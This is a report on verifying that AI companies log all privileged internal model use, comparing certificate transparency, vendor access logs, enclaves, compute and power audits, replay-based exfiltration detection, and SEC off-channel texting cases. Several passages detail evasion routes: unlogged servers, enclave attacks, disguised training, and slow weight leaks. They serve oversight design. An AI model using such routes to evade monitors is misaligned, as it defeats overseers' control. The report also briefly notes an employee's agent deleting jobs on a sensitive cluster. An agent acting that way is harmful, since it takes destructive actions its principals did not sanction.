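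Cloudflare lists three failures of its own. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that name a numerical address. The company had too many certificates for staff to keep up with manual reviews without better filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its addresses.

The public logs were still useful once someone had noticed the problem. Cloudflare could list the twelve certificates and confirm that the logs contained no others, which DigiNotar never managed to do. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates. But Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to shop cameras that nobody watches, which help to reconstruct a theft but do little to stop it. For 18 months, the unread logs likewise did little to protect anyone whose device trusted Fina.

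Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 do not, so the certificates would have worked in those programs even if Fina had left them out of the logs.

Both Symantec and Fina said the certificates were only tests. Chrome later gave authorities until 15 June 2026 to log every certificate they issue, and DigiCert, another large authority, announced that it would log its test certificates too. An AI company should also be reluctant to exempt anything from its log just because someone has labelled it a test.

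### Anthropic's log of staff who read customer data

Anthropic already has a signed, append-only log of one kind of staff access. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* documentation describes a service that notifies business customers when an employee has read their prompts or the model's answers. The log does not record employees' own use of models, so Ana Reyes's request to R-9 would not appear in it.

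When an Anthropic employee opens a customer's prompt or answer, the internal tool creates an event. The event contains the time, the message's identifier, the employee's department and a reason from a fixed list, but never the employee's name. An employee may view content for a safety review or to investigate an incident that affects the customer. The list also has two reasons for content that Anthropic keeps longer than usual, either for a policy investigation or for a child safety report. The customer receives the event within two business days.

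The service has many exclusions:

- Automated systems that scan content create no event, unless they preserve it.
- Consumer accounts, the Claude apps for businesses and the versions of Claude that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud operate are outside it.
- So are uploaded files and batch jobs.
- Customers have to ask for the service, and Anthropic decides whether they are eligible.

The signed log is new and still in beta. Anthropic's documentation from June 2026 described the events but no way to prove that they were complete or unchanged. Each customer with the new feature has a separate log, in which every new event has a numbered position. The customer can obtain a proof that an event is in the log and a consistency proof, and check both on its own computers. A customer that saves each signed head would therefore notice if Anthropic later removed an event or changed its reason. The proofs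 do not cover some details, such as one of the identifiers for the customer's workspace.

The proofs cover only views that created an event. According to Anthropic, an empty feed means that no human at the company has viewed the customer's content, but a customer cannot verify this from the feed, because an internal tool that failed to create events would also leave it empty. Customers who hold their own encryption keys can partly check, because their cloud provider records when Anthropic uses the key. But Anthropic's systems keep a key in memory for short periods, so a single view may not produce a separate record.

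Anthropic has shown that it can make internal tools log access by its staff, limit the permitted reasons for it to a short list, and let an outsider verify the result. To cover privileged model use, it would need to connect the gateways in front of its models to a similar log and find someone to verify that log in the customer's place.

Google has a comparable service, Access Transparency, which is on by default for every organisation that uses Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. It records when staff acted on a customer's content, why (for example, a support case number) and where they were. Google Workspace's *Access Transparency* covers Google's office software, including work that a customer requested by phone. These logs also cover staff who handle customer data.

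Apple's log covers software instead of people. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a hash of every software version that runs on these servers in a public append-only log. A phone sends data to a server only after the server proves that it runs a logged version. Apple therefore cannot secretly give one server a version that copies users' requests, because phones would not send data to that server. Of the three companies' logs, only Apple's has an equivalent of the browser that rejects an unlogged certificate.

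### Where the comparison with certificates fails

Certificate Transparency divides the work among organisations with different interests. Inside an AI company, one employer controls nearly all of it.

| Job | Web certificates | Use of a frontier model today |
|---|---|---|
| Create the event | Certificate authority | Employee, or an agent acting for one |
| Keep the log | At least two independent operators | The company |
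| Refuse whatever is not in the log | Browser maker | Nobody outside the company |
| Recognise a bad entry | Owner of the web address | The company's own reviewers |

The biggest problem is that no outsider refuses an unlogged prompt the way a browser refuses an unlogged certificate. Certificate authorities have to log their certificates because nobody would buy one that browsers reject. A server that has the model's weights will answer a prompt whether or not it is logged, unless someone has locked the hardware or the weights so that they work only with a log.

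The company could program its model servers, like browsers, to require a signed promise from an outside log's operator before they answer. This would stop an ordinary employee from bypassing the log. But an executive could order engineers to remove the check, whereas Symantec's executives could not order Google to change Chrome. Unless outsiders control the check, they must rely on the company to log each access, as they relied on Fina, whose certificates came to light because the authority happened to log them.

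Publishing a web certificate reveals little, because the website already shows it to every visitor. A published list of who used R-9 and why would reveal unreleased research and the names of people an attacker might try to bribe. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to designing logs that the public can check, suggests publishing only the hashes of sensitive data, but outsiders cannot tell from a hash whether an entry describes misuse.

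Even with the full entries, most readers could not tell whether an entry was legitimate. Transparency.dev points out that only the owner of an address can know whether a certificate for it is false. The owner is also the victim of a false certificate, and so wants to find it. Reyes can likewise check an entry in her name, since she knows whether she sent the request. But if she lent someone her login, she has no wish to report it, and an executive who misuses a model will not report the entry either. Other people harmed by the misuse often would never see the log.

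### What an AI company could publish

An AI company could publish its tree heads, together with a few totals that reveal little about any individual. The figures below are invented, and are for a company that logs 1.95 million entries a day.

| Published item | Example | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tree head and number of entries, every minute | 1,440 heads a day | A rewritten history, or a pause in logging |
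| Entries by access level | Queries 1,948,000; fine-tuning and model internals 1,900; weights 100 | A sudden rise in changes to models |
| Use with refusals off | 41,000 entries by 62 people | A powerful model in ever fewer hands |
| Emergency access | 3 cases, 1 still without a review | Emergencies that become routine |

The third row is the most relevant to the fear that a few leaders will keep a dangerous model to themselves. If the number of people using any model with refusals turned off fell from 62 to 2 while the number of log entries rose, the board and the press could ask who those two people were.

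Totals can reveal business secrets. Competitors might infer from a jump in fine-tuning that a new model is coming, so the company could publish the totals a month late or as ranges. The heads have to be published immediately to be useful, and they reveal how busy the company is.

The company could also lie about the totals. The Merkle tree can include a count in every branch, much as Crosby and Wallach's design includes flags, so that the company cannot change a total later without detection. To find sessions that the company mislabelled from the start, someone would still need permission to open individual entries and compare them with other records.

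Four groups could monitor the log. Witnesses such as a university, a regulator and a rival company could automatically countersign the log's heads without learning anything about the entries. Employees could receive a weekly list of the entries in their own names, which would expose a stolen login but not one they had lent to someone else. Auditors with permission to read entries would look for misuse, and journalists and legislators could follow the totals.

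The auditors would need protection from the kind of noise that caused Cloudflare to fail. Laurie warned that a log too large for anyone to watch may as well not exist. Only about 43,000 of the company's 1.95 million daily entries need close attention because they involve disabled refusals, fine-tuning, model internals or weights. Software can group those entries by person and project. Since 62 people use models without refusals, an auditor could review each person's activity every week.

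Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. Browser makers can stop trusting a log or a certificate authority, which then loses its customers. An AI company faces no comparable penalty if it signs two different histories or publishes no heads for a weekend. A regulator could create one by treating an unexplained gap as a reportable incident, and a board could require the company to suspend guardrail-free access until the witnesses sign again.

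## Finding model use that was never logged

A perfectly sealed log can still omit the one session that matters. For example, Ana Reyes could send her prompts to a copy of R-9 on a test server that nobody connected to the log. To make the log complete, a company has to block access that bypasses it and compare the log with measurements taken elsewhere. Measurements of computing power can expose a large hidden project, but the company has to rely mostly on blocking unlogged access to guard against a few hidden conversations.

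### Routes around the log

Companies publish little about their internal model use, so the list below is based on how they generally build and serve models. A given company may have more or fewer of these routes.

| Route | Why it exists | Gap to close |
|---|---|---|
| Research and debugging servers | Engineers run a model outside the main system to find faults | Servers that load weights but send nothing to the log |
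| Evaluation and retraining jobs | Tests and fine-tuning run in bulk, often with nobody present | Runs with no named owner, or no record of the weights they produce |
| Copies of weights | Backups, experiments, versions compressed for cheaper chips | Copies that nobody lists or deletes |
| Partner clouds | Cloud companies serve the model from their own data centres | Logs that the partner's administrators control |
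| Contractor environments | Evaluators work on their own employers' platforms | Requests that the company cannot trace to a person |
| Government installations | Classified networks have no link to the company | Use that the company cannot see at all |

Most of these gaps arise innocently, but a dishonest insider can still use a forgotten test server. Outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment.

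### An inventory and one gateway

A company can start with a list of every place where its weights exist, including backups and partners' data centres. Each entry should include the copy's hash, its location, the person responsible for it, the reason it exists and its deletion date. Software can then search the company's storage and compare what it finds with the list. A fine-tuned or compressed copy has a different hash from the original, so the search should also report any unlisted file large enough to hold a model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. Big datasets will cause false alarms, but there are few enough files of that size for people to check them.

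The search does not cover unplugged disks or a partner's storage. The administrators who run it can also leave a copy off the list, so someone outside their team should repeat it.

The next step is to send all requests through one gateway, which identifies the user and logs each request before passing it on. Every model server then has to reject requests without the gateway's signature, even from the staff who maintain the servers. If a server skips this check, people can use it without creating a log entry.

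Debugging is hard to monitor because an engineer who wants to know why a server keeps crashing may have to log in to the machine itself, where the gateway has no control. The company can ask engineers to reproduce faults with a harmless model first, but some faults appear only with the real weights. It can also record engineers' sessions on the machine, although an administrator of the machine may be able to switch off the recording.

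Partners could run the same gateway software and send their tree heads to the company's witnesses. On a classified network, the agency has to run the gateway and the log itself, and inspectors with security clearance have to check them.

### Weights that open only for logging code

A stricter design makes the weights useless without the log. It relies on secure enclaves, sealed parts of a processor that run known code and can prove to outsiders which code it is. The process has four steps:

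1. The company stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. A server starts the model software inside an enclave. The processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a key built into the chip, which is called attestation.
3. A separate key service checks the signature, looks up the hash on a list of approved versions, and sends the decryption key to that enclave.
4. The software decrypts the weights, and answers each request only after the log has confirmed that it stored the entry.

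An engineer who copies the file gets only encrypted data. If the engineer removes the logging from the software, the software's hash changes and the key service does not release the key. If enclaves worked perfectly, this would close the debugging route and the gateway's other gaps.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on chip maker AMD's enclave technology, warns that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If an approved version contains a switch that skips logging for one account, every attestation still succeeds. Users also have to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of the root keys.

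Physical attacks are a bigger problem here than in ordinary cloud computing. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker fits a small device between a server's memory modules and their sockets. Both work because current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time. A full fix requires new hardware. The paper notes that a guarded data centre makes such attacks harder. This helps a cloud customer worried about intruders, but it gives an AI company's board less assurance, because the guards and technicians answer to the company's executives, and an executive is the insider this design is meant to withstand.

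Some attacks need only software, so the attacker doesn't have to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with that secret could fake the proof in step 2, so the key service would have to stop trusting the affected chips.

Two further weaknesses lie outside the processor. The weights exist unencrypted during training unless the company also trains inside enclaves. Whoever controls the list of approved versions can add a version that does not log use, so the list needs an owner the chief executive cannot overrule.

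### Receipts

A company can reject results that come without proof of their origin, instead of guarding the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a secure processor beside each accelerator (a chip specialised for AI) attaches a receipt to every intermediate result. The receipt records how much computation went into the result and can include hashes of the data used. An auditor can trace the receipts from a finished model back to its random starting values and add up all the computation along the way.

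*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example of what this would catch. A developer with its own data centre could report that 80% of its computing served users and 20% went to training, when all of it went to one training run. Ordinary accounting might miss the lie, but the receipts attached to the new model would add up to far more than 20% of the total.

For an AI company, receipts would be most useful against secretly altered models. The deployment system could reject any weights that lack a complete chain of receipts, so nobody could deploy a secretly fine-tuned model through the normal route. Receipts are nearly useless against harmful advice, such as an attack plan, because a person can read it on a screen and act on it without a receipt.

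### Comparing the log with the machines

Companies already count accelerator-hours because the chips are expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how a data-centre operator could use such counts to show that it obeys a treaty. If verified jobs account for nearly all the chip time, too little is left for a violation. An auditor can compare a company's log with its chip time in the same way to look for unlogged model use.

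When the model runs on rented chips, the cloud company's bills are a good independent source because the AI company's staff cannot edit them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) outlines a similar audit, in which cloud providers add up each customer's jobs and check the total against the hours billed. A customer could evade this audit by splitting work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

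Suppose an AI company has 10,000 accelerators. In 30 days they provide 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The jobs in the log, together with recorded idle time and repairs, account for 98.5% of these hours. That leaves 108,000 accelerator-hours unaccounted for, the equivalent of 150 accelerators running all month.

If each accelerator handles 250 tokens a second, close to the rate in Reyes's specimen entry (43,100 tokens in 168 chip-seconds), it processes 900,000 tokens an hour. The unexplained accelerator-hours would then be enough for about 97 billion tokens, slightly more than the staff's agents use in a working day by the earlier estimate. At 2,500 tokens a second, the same hours could include ten times as much unlogged use.

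| Hidden use | Accelerator-hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation (900,000 tokens) | 1 | 0.00001% |
| One person's team of agents for a day (70 million tokens) | 78 | 0.001% |
| 20 accelerators all month | 14,400 | 0.2% |
| 500 accelerators for two weeks | 168,000 | 2.3% |

If the unexplained share normally varies between 1.4% and 1.6%, a project using 500 accelerators would stand out immediately, but one using 20 could go unnoticed for months because its use is no larger than the normal variation. An executive who had one long conversation with R-9 every day for a year would use 365 of the year's 87.6 million accelerator-hours.

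The comparison also depends on how many hours the auditor credits to each logged job. A dishonest operator can overstate a job's hours and use the surplus for something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would calculate the hours from the work itself:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (the chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves, and it ranges from below 1% to around 90%. A logged training run of 10²⁴ operations, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, needs about 694,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 556,000 at 50%. An operator who reached 50% while the auditor assumed 40% could therefore hide 139,000 hours of other use, more than the unexplained remainder above. Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor assume a high figure. But if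 the auditor assumes 50%, an honest company that reaches only 40% cannot explain 139,000 of its hours, and the auditor has to rerun part of the job or help the company become more efficient.

Checking reads of the weight files is a better way to find small-scale use. A server has to load the weights before it can answer anything, and the storage system can record each load. Every load should match an approved job or deployment in the log, so the check would expose an unlisted test server when it started, even one used for a single conversation. But a server may then run for weeks without reading the weights again, so this check can't detect unlogged prompts to an approved server.

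Network traffic can reveal some unlogged use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. An auditor can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 0.1% false records, 3,200 checks find at least one 96% of the time.

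Random checks are less likely to catch unlogged use when it involves only a few prompts. If 20 of two million answers were unlogged, or 0.001% of the traffic, 3,200 checks would have only about a 3% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance would take around 300,000 checks. Cankaya and colleagues rely on sampling because a full check means repeating the computation in a secure facility. Matching an answer to a log entry takes much less computation, so a company could do that for every answer that leaves the cluster.

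The device is still only a design, although its inventors expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would catch results as they leave the data centre, but it would not stop hidden work inside or catch results that someone reads there.

### What power meters detect

Several recent experiments test whether electricity use can reveal what a chip is doing, and nearly all of them look for hidden training. This could help catch an insider who secretly retrains a model to remove its refusals or make it loyal, but an unlogged prompt draws the same kind of power as a logged one.

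Chips report their own power use, temperature and memory traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip during 1,404 runs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises. Collecting the readings adds no overhead, and a cloud company can use them to check a tenant, who does not control the underlying machine. The readings are weak evidence when the suspect owns the machine because, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the suspect can invent them or replay old ones from permitted work.

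Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models new to their software. Training stands out because power dips briefly and deeply when the chip updates the weights. They tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes small weight updates with ordinary inference, 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The method needs a probe on the hardware and probably inspectors on site.

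Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did without examples of training. The software learned only what the declared work looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. On one H200 it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That sounds excellent until one multiplies it by 10,000 accelerators. If the rate held, they would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. (A rate based on one alarm is of course very uncertain.)

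The same monitor can also fail without any sign. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised training runs and raised no alarms during honest work. Whoever makes the first recordings has to be sure that the operator is not cheating at the time.

A meter on the whole building is easier to install and protect. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange data, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, but only in simulated data. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. A day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of those runs, and in small-scale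 tests the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to train the model equally well. However, the simulation treats small fine-tuning jobs as background noise, and a small job is enough to remove a model's refusals.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a power meter can show how much computation took place. Power equals the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus overhead. On the Nvidia A100 tested, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the number format. An operator can therefore do the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the difference for undeclared work. At least 41% of the chip's capacity could stay hidden this way. With the tightest extra restrictions, including reruns of the declared work, the limit on hidden capacity fell to 5.9%. For the company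 with 7.2 million accelerator-hours, 5.9% is about 425,000 accelerator-hours, almost four times the remainder that its log leaves unexplained. A meter is more useful for showing that chips were busy when the log records them as idle.

### Replaying logged answers

A company can also test whether the answers in its log came from the model named there. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can recompute the choices.

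*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a detector based on this. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate trusted server replays a secret random sample and looks for tokens that the model should not have chosen. Small rounding differences between machines occasionally make honest replays disagree, which left about 2% of tokens open to doubt in these experiments.

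They worried mainly that an intruder on the model's server could smuggle out the weights bit by bit through the choice of words in ordinary answers. A stolen copy is the worst gap because no company log covers its use. On a model with 30 billion weights, the detector cut the information that an intruder could hide to below 0.5%, with a false-positive rate under 1%. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one.

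Replaying an answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the server can check all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. If a company replayed one answer in a hundred at a third of the original cost, its computing bill would rise by about 0.3%. The specimen log entry would need an extra field for the seed, and the company would have to keep the content for as long as it wanted to replay it.

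To decide how many odd tokens justify an alarm, the monitor in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises after an answer with a suspicious mismatch and falls after one without, and the alarm sounds at 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below about 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, as long as normal traffic stays like the traffic used to set it up. In every trial, the monitor caught an intruder who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could leak data slowly enough to escape. On one model, the monitor never detected a leak of 0.03 bits per token in 250 answers. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take over 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400.

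Replay is a good check on the access log field that names the model. If someone had swapped in a doctored version of R-9, its answers would probably differ from the replay. But Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log is complete and that nobody can alter it unnoticed, so replay cannot find a conversation that was never logged. Their design addresses this by letting an answer leave the data centre only if it belongs to a recorded prompt.

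### When the log fails

Entries can go missing on the approved route too. Jing found that programs reading the log silently skipped damaged lines, in addition to the records lost when several programs wrote at once. A company can catch such losses by comparing three counts every minute: requests the gateway passed on, answers the model servers produced, and entries in the log. Unlike accelerator-hours, these counts can reveal a single missing entry, provided the server is on the inventory and its administrators are honest.

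Retries could inflate the counts, because the gateway has to resend an entry if it gets no confirmation, and the log might then contain that entry twice. Beshane's prototype detects an exact repeat and returns the original receipt without adding a record. After a crash, it will not open a log with a gap in its numbering. The prototype checked and sorted 100,000 records in just under a second, so a day's two million might take about 20 seconds.

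A company also has to decide what the gateway does when the logging service is down. It can refuse all requests (failing closed) or let them through unlogged (failing open). A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 70 requests a second, failing open would leave up to 180,000 requests unlogged, and failing closed would stop 3,000 people from working.

A gateway that fails open loses log entries and, worse, lets anyone who can crash the logging service create an unlogged period whenever they want. If the gateway fails closed, the same person can only halt the company's work, which everybody notices.

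The local log suggested earlier for emergencies could also record ordinary prompts until the service returns. At 2 kilobytes an entry, 43 minutes of traffic takes up less than half a gigabyte. Entries are easier to tamper with while they wait in the local log, so the company should limit the wait, perhaps to an hour, after which the gateway refuses ordinary requests too. The gateway should refuse requests for guardrail-free models, fine-tuning and access to weights as soon as the service goes down, except in an emergency. Few people need these at any given moment, and they are the uses an insider would most want to go unlogged.

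None of this shows whether logging works on a server that everyone assumes is connected. An auditor can test that by sending harmless requests to every server on the inventory, at unannounced times, and checking that each one was logged. Kimpson recommends a similar test for power monitors, using training that the software should recognise. A working monitor flagged all of that training, while a silently broken one flagged 0.17%. The test requests should come from real accounts, including those of executives, because someone may have set the logging to skip a particular person. At Anthropic, an employee's agent deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster, and one test from that employee's account beforehand would have exposed the logging gap.

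## Off-the-record channels and the experience of financial regulators

An employee can keep an AI session off the record by working on a device the company never records, such as a private laptop, without tampering with the log or finding a server it doesn't cover. American banks and brokers have had the same problem with text messages, and two regulators have fined them more than $3 billion for it since December 2021.

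### The duty to keep messages

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, requires brokers to keep communications that relate to their "business as such". Brokers must keep these messages for three years and investment advisers, under a separate rule, for five, according to *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, a letter from SIFMA, a securities industry trade association. The records are mostly useful for investigating other matters. When the SEC announced the first big penalty for failing to keep such records, its then chair, Gary Gensler, mentioned the 2013 foreign exchange scandal, in which the offenders had used unofficial channels.

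Until 2022 the rule also dictated how brokers stored electronic records. The SEC adopted that part in 1997, when optical disks and microfilm were widely used, according to National Law Review's *WORM Turns*. It required write-once storage so that a broker could not rewrite or erase a record before an inspector asked for it. But many brokers ran their business on databases that changed all day, and write-once storage suited these poorly. The law firm Davis Polk (2022) reports that they had long seen little benefit in the write-once copies.

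In October 2022 the SEC added the audit trail as an alternative to write-once storage. According to Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022), a system qualifies if it "permits original records to be re-created if altered, over-written, or erased". It has to keep a time-stamped history of changes and deletions, including who made them. The history covers required records, not drafts. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of a broker's daily list of purchases and sales, which needs an audit trail even though the running updates behind it do not.

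An AI company could use both methods. Write-once storage suits prompt logs, because nobody ever needs to update their entries. Tickets and approvals do need updating, for example when a project's end date moves, so an audit trail suits them better. It would show a reviewer what Ana Reyes's ticket said on the day she used R-9. The weakness of an audit trail is that the firm's own software writes it, and Rule 17a-4 does not require anyone outside the firm to hold a hash of it.

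Storage rules also do little to prevent mistakes. JPMorgan accidentally deleted millions of archived emails, and the SEC penalised the bank even though a vendor had made the error, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Penalizes JPMorgan for Deleting Electronic Communications*. And the rules cannot preserve a message that never enters the system.

### What JPMorgan's staff did on their phones

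On 17 December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps. Its employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. The bank's policy prohibited this, and the bank had kept none of the messages.

JPMorgan employees did not hide their off-the-record messaging from others at the firm. In the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the bank admits that the practice was firm-wide from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and that managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the policy, took part. When the SEC sent subpoenas in other investigations, the bank frequently did not search its employees' phones, so some evidence reached the SEC late or not at all.

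The CFTC discovered JPMorgan's use of unapproved communication channels by accident, while investigating some of the bank's trading. It had subpoenaed the bank for certain communications. A third party then supplied messages showing that JPMorgan's traders had been texting, and that the bank should have produced some of their texts under the subpoenas (CFTC, 2021). When the agency raised this with JPMorgan, the bank replied that it was aware of widespread and longstanding use of unapproved channels. The practice dated back to at least July 2015, according to the CFTC's order.

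### The size of the campaign and the part supervisors played

The SEC opened more investigations and invited other firms to come forward. By November 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties (SEC, 2024). More than $600 million of that came in fiscal year 2024, over a quarter of the civil penalties the agency obtained that year.

The latest official count, from an SEC statement of April 2026, is 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022, or about $24 million per action (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The number of firms is higher, presumably because one action can cover several related companies. The CFTC's orders of 2021 and 2022 add at least $785 million.

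Neither agency seems to have published the share of cases in which supervisors themselves took part. Three of their announcements give a rough idea.

| Announcement | Firms | Penalties | Did senior staff take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and CFTC, December 2021 | JPMorgan | $200 million | Yes, including managing directors |
| CFTC, September 2022 | 11 institutions | Over $710 million | Yes, according to every order |
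| SEC, January 2025 | 12 firms | $63.1 million | Yes, according to a statement about the firms as a group |

The penalties in the second row come from CFTC (2022), and the finding about senior staff comes from FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $710M fine on 11 financial institutions for unapproved communication methods*. The last row is from the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025), which refers to "supervisors and senior managers" without breaking this down by firm.

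So senior people took part at almost every firm these announcements cover, but that doesn't show that they texted more than their juniors. A few managing directors are enough for a finding that senior people took part, and the orders are settlements that repeat much of the same wording.

### How regulators found messages that nobody had kept

The JPMorgan case depended on someone else's copy of the messages, and a regulator can't count on receiving one. In the SEC cases that followed in September 2022, firms therefore collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of their senior and junior bankers and traders. This works because a phone keeps messages until somebody deletes them, but some people do delete them. The CFTC cites its 2021 complaint accusing a trader of making false or misleading statements about deleting messages it had asked him to preserve.

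Many firms had an incentive to report themselves. PJT Partners did so and paid $600,000 in January 2025, while the other penalties announced with it ranged from $4 million to $12 million. The SEC said PJT would have paid significantly more if it had not reported itself, though the exact discount can't be worked out from these figures because the firms differ in size. Employees "at senior levels" had been texting too, according to the order against PJT (quoted by NYU SEED, a database of SEC cases), so a firm could get the discount even when its own leaders were at fault. Seward & Kissel (2024), a law firm, describes an investment adviser that paid no penalty after it reported its violations, fixed them and cooperated.

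An AI company could make its employees a similar offer, such as lighter treatment for anyone who reports an unlogged session within a week. The offer would do little, however, unless employees thought they might otherwise get caught. Other banks had reason to think so after JPMorgan's case, which showed that messages on an outsider's phone could expose them.

### The case against the campaign

In September 2024, SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from one of the settlements. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) quotes their objection that "it does not appear that firms have an achievable path to compliance". A firm can ban texting, train its staff and supply an app that saves every message, and still break the rule if one banker answers a client's text outside the app.

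SIFMA made a similar complaint in its letter. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* summarises it as an objection to strict liability, under which a firm's good-faith efforts don't count. According to Gibson Dunn, another law firm, SIFMA would narrow the record-keeping duty to formal, client-facing messages about the substance of the business. Firms would no longer have to archive many informal messages, but the change might also exempt messages between two traders fixing a price, since neither is the other's client. The fund industry also objected in ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), which calls the penalties on asset managers "vastly disproportionate".

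A firm called Arete argued in court that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that no court had ever interpreted it. The judge still let the recordkeeping charge go ahead, according to Choe and Patrone's article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

Critics of the campaign now run the SEC. Paul Atkins, who became its chair in 2025, called its handling of these cases "not the way a regulator should act", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief* (2025). According to the April 2026 statement, the campaign misallocated resources and identified no direct harm to investors. Peirce's resignation in October 2026 left Atkins and Uyeda as the only commissioners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

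White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* describes the settlements of January 2025 as possibly the last wave. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (November 2026) does not include off-channel messages in its list of the kinds of compliance case that the SEC still brings. Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026) argues that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has not made the same shift.

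The rule itself is still in force. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), the SEC planned two recordkeeping proposals for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". By early December, the SEC did not appear to have published either proposal.

An AI company will hear the complaint about direct harm from its own staff, and an unlogged session with R-9 does hurt nobody merely by being unlogged. The harm from a missing record is usually that someone cannot prove a different offence, and nobody can count the offences that stayed hidden this way. In 2021 the SEC said that JPMorgan's missing messages had hindered several investigations and that some of the evidence was permanently unavailable. The critics' complaint about proportion is stronger, because $24 million is a large penalty for messages that may have been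 mostly about lunch and meeting times.

The SEC turned out to have gaps in its own records. It agreed to pay the crypto exchange Coinbase $150,000 after a freedom-of-information request revealed deleted agency texts, according to Global Relay's *Off-channel communications*. (Global Relay sells message archiving, so it has an interest in such stories.)

### Whether the texting stopped

Nobody seems to have published measurements of off-channel messaging before and after the penalties. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* credits the campaign with boosting firms' compliance efforts, but greater effort doesn't necessarily mean that bankers send fewer off-channel messages. The drop in cases since January 2025 isn't evidence of a decline in messaging either, because the SEC changed its priorities.

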